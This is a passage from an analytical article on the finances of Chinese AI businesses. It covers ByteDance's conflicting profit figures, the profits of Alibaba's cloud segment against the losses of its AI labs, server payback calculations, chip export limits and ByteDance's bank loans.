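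Reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit seem to conflict. In April, Chinese media reported that net profit had fallen more than 70% in 2025. A person familiar with the matter blamed spending on AI chips, models and computing in the second half of the year, according to Yang in *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*. But 董 cites The Information's figure of $42 billion in profit for 2025, up 27%.

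Both can be true because they measure profit differently. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, said the 70% fall was calculated under International Financial Reporting Standards and came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs (Caixin, *Tech Brief (April 21)*, 2026). Without those, he said, profit grew. He also said the operating margin had slipped in the second half, partly because of investment in new businesses, but less steeply than the reports suggested (The Standard, *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*).

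Preferred stock can produce a large loss on paper when a company becomes more valuable. Investors in private companies often hold shares that they can convert or ask the company to buy back, and accounting rules may treat such shares as debt. If investors hold $10 billion of them and the company's valuation rises by half, the debt becomes $15 billion and the company records a $5 billion loss, even though it has paid no one.

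The figures support Li's account. The South China Morning Post estimated that a 70% fall from about $33 billion in 2024 would leave about $10 billion, index.vn reports. The Information's $42 billion, after 27% growth, also implies $33 billion for 2024. Since the two measures start from the same amount, the gap of about $32 billion comes from what each counted for 2025. AI equipment could hardly explain a fall of $23 billion, or about RMB156 billion. That is slightly more than ByteDance's entire reported AI infrastructure spending in 2025, and companies spread the cost of equipment over several years in their accounts.

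Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) put profit at about $40 billion for the first three quarters alone, which would leave only $2 billion for the fourth if the full-year total was $42 billion. Bloomberg and The Information may again have used different measures. The Information's figures are the best guide to the trend into 2026, and they show a modest fall in profit.

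### Alibaba's cloud earns money and its labs lose it

Unlike ByteDance's leaked totals, Alibaba's accounts separate selling computing from developing models and apps. The profit measure here is adjusted EBITA, which leaves out interest, tax, share-based pay and some one-off items but deducts the yearly cost of servers.

| RMB billion | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
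|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cloud and Compute Services | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI Labs and Applications | -3.2 | -13.9 | About -11 (estimate) |
| Both segments | -0.8 | -8.2 | About -2 (estimate) |
| Capital expenditure | 38.7 | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | -18.8 | -44.7 | -34.5 |

The June figures come from Alibaba. September's cloud profit is calculated from the 14.5% margin that 第一财经 reports. The September estimate for the labs subtracts e-commerce and cloud from Alibaba's total profit and assumes that everything else lost as much as in June. It could easily be wrong by RMB2 billion. But an improvement is plausible, because Alibaba told investors in August that it expected the labs' loss to narrow as it spent less on marketing the Qwen app and trained models more efficiently.

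In the June quarter, the labs lost more than RMB4 for every RMB1 of revenue. Some of the labs' spending probably went to the cloud segment for computing, so the cloud segment's profit looks better on its own than alongside the labs' loss.

Much of the spending on equipment has not yet been deducted from these profits. Alibaba spent RMB118 billion on capital expenditure in the two quarters. If all of it went on servers lasting five years, depreciation would add about RMB5.9 billion to costs every quarter, equal to two-thirds of the cloud segment's profit in the September quarter. Some of the money went on buildings, which last longer, but cloud sales still have to keep growing quickly to sustain the profit.

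Alibaba attributes the rise in spending to faster expansion, more expensive chip components, a larger number of ordinary processors for AI agents and the uneven timing of deliveries. By the end of June it had spent RMB190 billion of the RMB380 billion three-year budget it announced in February 2025. It held RMB474.5 billion in cash and similar investments, so it could keep spending at this rate for some time. Its finance chief, Toby Xu, said in November that he wanted free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, to turn positive as soon as possible.

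Tencent has increased its spending even more abruptly, with capital expenditure up 528% in the September quarter, according to 智东西's headline. If that is growth from the roughly RMB13 billion Tencent spent in the same quarter of 2025, the total was about RMB82 billion, more than Alibaba spent. This spending is separate from the RMB15.2 billion that new AI products took off Tencent's quarterly profit, but depreciation on the new equipment will reduce future profits.

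### How long a server takes to pay for itself

Xu told investors in August that Alibaba's AI servers typically earn back their cost within three years and last five, according to Statementdog. Another executive said the payback time could fall to two and a half years or even two, as margins rise and Alibaba uses more of its own chips.

An example shows what that claim depends on. An H200 chip from the American company Nvidia costs about $20,000, according to The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026*, so eight cost $160,000. If the rest of the server, networking and a share of the building cost another $90,000, the total is $250,000. If the owner rents out each chip for $2 an hour and customers pay for 80% of the hours, the server brings in about $112,000 a year. Subtracting an assumed $25,000 a year for power and upkeep leaves $87,000, so the owner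 recovers the $250,000 in 2.9 years.

| Price per chip per hour | 50% of hours paid for | 80% of hours paid for | 95% of hours paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 9.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| $2.00 | 5.5 years | 2.9 years | 2.3 years |
| $2.50 | 4.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years |

Over five years, the server in the middle of the table makes $186,000 more than it cost. A 25% price cut reduces that to $45,000. If the price starts at $2 and falls 20% every year, the server only just pays for itself before it wears out.

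Payback depends as much on the share of hours that customers pay for as on how busy the chips are. If a server is busy 80% of the time but three-eighths of that work is for free chatbot users, customers pay for only 50% of its hours. It therefore belongs in the 50% column, where payback takes 5.5 years at $2 an hour. ByteDance has the largest free chatbot in China, so Alibaba's three-year payback can't be assumed to apply to it.

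The August call also included a rule for when Alibaba's AI business would fund its own growth. If servers earn back their cost in three years, the business has positive cash flow as long as it grows by less than 33% a year. Servers that cost RMB30 billion return RMB10 billion a year, which is enough to buy a third more servers. With a payback of two and a half years, the limit rises to 40%. Alibaba's AI revenue has been more than doubling each year, so it is choosing to spend cash on faster growth. The rule leaves out the cost of replacing old servers and developing models.

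### Scarce chips hold down sales and hold up prices

Chinese companies cannot buy all the advanced chips they want. American export rules restrict what Nvidia may sell them, and Chinese authorities can also block purchases. The Standard reported in December 2025 that President Trump had lifted a ban on selling the H200 to China, but that opposition in both countries could still hinder sales. If the sales went ahead, ByteDance was likely to buy 20,000 of the chips.

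That order would cost $400 million and fill 2,500 servers. If each server earned $112,000 a year, as in the example, together they would bring in $280 million, or 7% of ByteDance's $4 billion. An export decision can therefore visibly affect sales. 高 and 陈 write that Doubao would use more computing power if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips for training and more Chinese ones for running models.

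Companies have partly worked around the shortage. ByteDance rents computing power abroad and has a $25 billion project in Thailand, though November's US limits on Chinese companies using overseas data centres threaten this approach. It is also developing its own chips for running models, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Alibaba already uses its own Zhenwu chips to serve more than 650 outside customers and plans to release the next version in early 2027.

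The same shortage helps keep prices up. A supplier with 1,000 servers and enough demand for 1,300 can turn away the customers who pay least. Alibaba did something like this when it cut back low-margin cloud business, and Xu credited tight supply with helping to raise the segment's margin. The shortage also raises equipment prices, so suppliers don't keep all of the gain.

Alibaba expects the shortage to last until at least 2030. As evidence that equipment keeps its value, it cites Nvidia V100 chips bought in 2018 that are still running at full capacity. But almost any working chip will be busy during a shortage, and Alibaba did not say what it charges for using the V100s. A server bought in late 2026 with a three-year payback would make its profit between late 2029 and late 2031. If supply catches up in 2030, prices could fall during those years.

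### Early investment, or revenue that does not cover its costs?

A rough yearly account of ByteDance's large-model business, based on July's revenue and LatePost's estimate for free Doubao, helps to judge between the two views. The margin on paid use is a guess, set below Seedance's because language models cost more to run.

| At July's pace | RMB billion a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 27.2 |
| Running models for paying customers, at a 50% gross margin | -13.6 |
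| Running free Doubao | -12.0 |
| Left for training, research, staff and marketing | 1.6 |

With a 70% margin on all revenue, about RMB7 billion would be left before training costs. With a 30% margin, the business would already be almost RMB4 billion short. If only a quarter of the RMB200 billion equipment budget went on training, that equipment would cost RMB10 billion a year over five years, which is more than the RMB7 billion left in the better case. The business as a whole is therefore almost certainly losing money.

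Those who see these costs as early investment can accept that and point to how fast sales have grown since 2025. The cost of training can also be spread over more customers, and Alibaba's rising cloud margin suggests that selling computing is already profitable. 高 and 陈 recall that ByteDance's news app Toutiao began selling advertisements within two years, while Kuaishou waited until growth in short video was fading and paid much more to catch up.

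Sceptics reply that growth also makes the free service more expensive, and that even a better model soon has to be replaced. 虎嗅网 argues that Doubao would not cover its costs even if a larger share of its users paid. Growth may also slow. LatePost reported in June that Seedance's revenue growth had slowed, and that both Seedance and Kling needed better models to win customers in more industries. If growth slows while ByteDance is still adding servers, customers will pay for a smaller share of the servers' time.

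The sceptics are right about the present, but ByteDance has the money to be wrong for longer than a start-up can. Its 2025 profit of $42 billion would cover an equipment budget of RMB200 billion ($29 billion) but not one of $70 billion, which may be why it turned to bank loans. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that the company had sought $20 billion and lined up $29.6 billion in September. 丁 gives the initial interest rate as 0.68 percentage points above a standard American benchmark, down from 0.85 on its earlier offshore borrowing. The banks were lending to the owner of Douyin and TikTok, so the low rate is weak evidence of whether they expect the AI business to make a profit.
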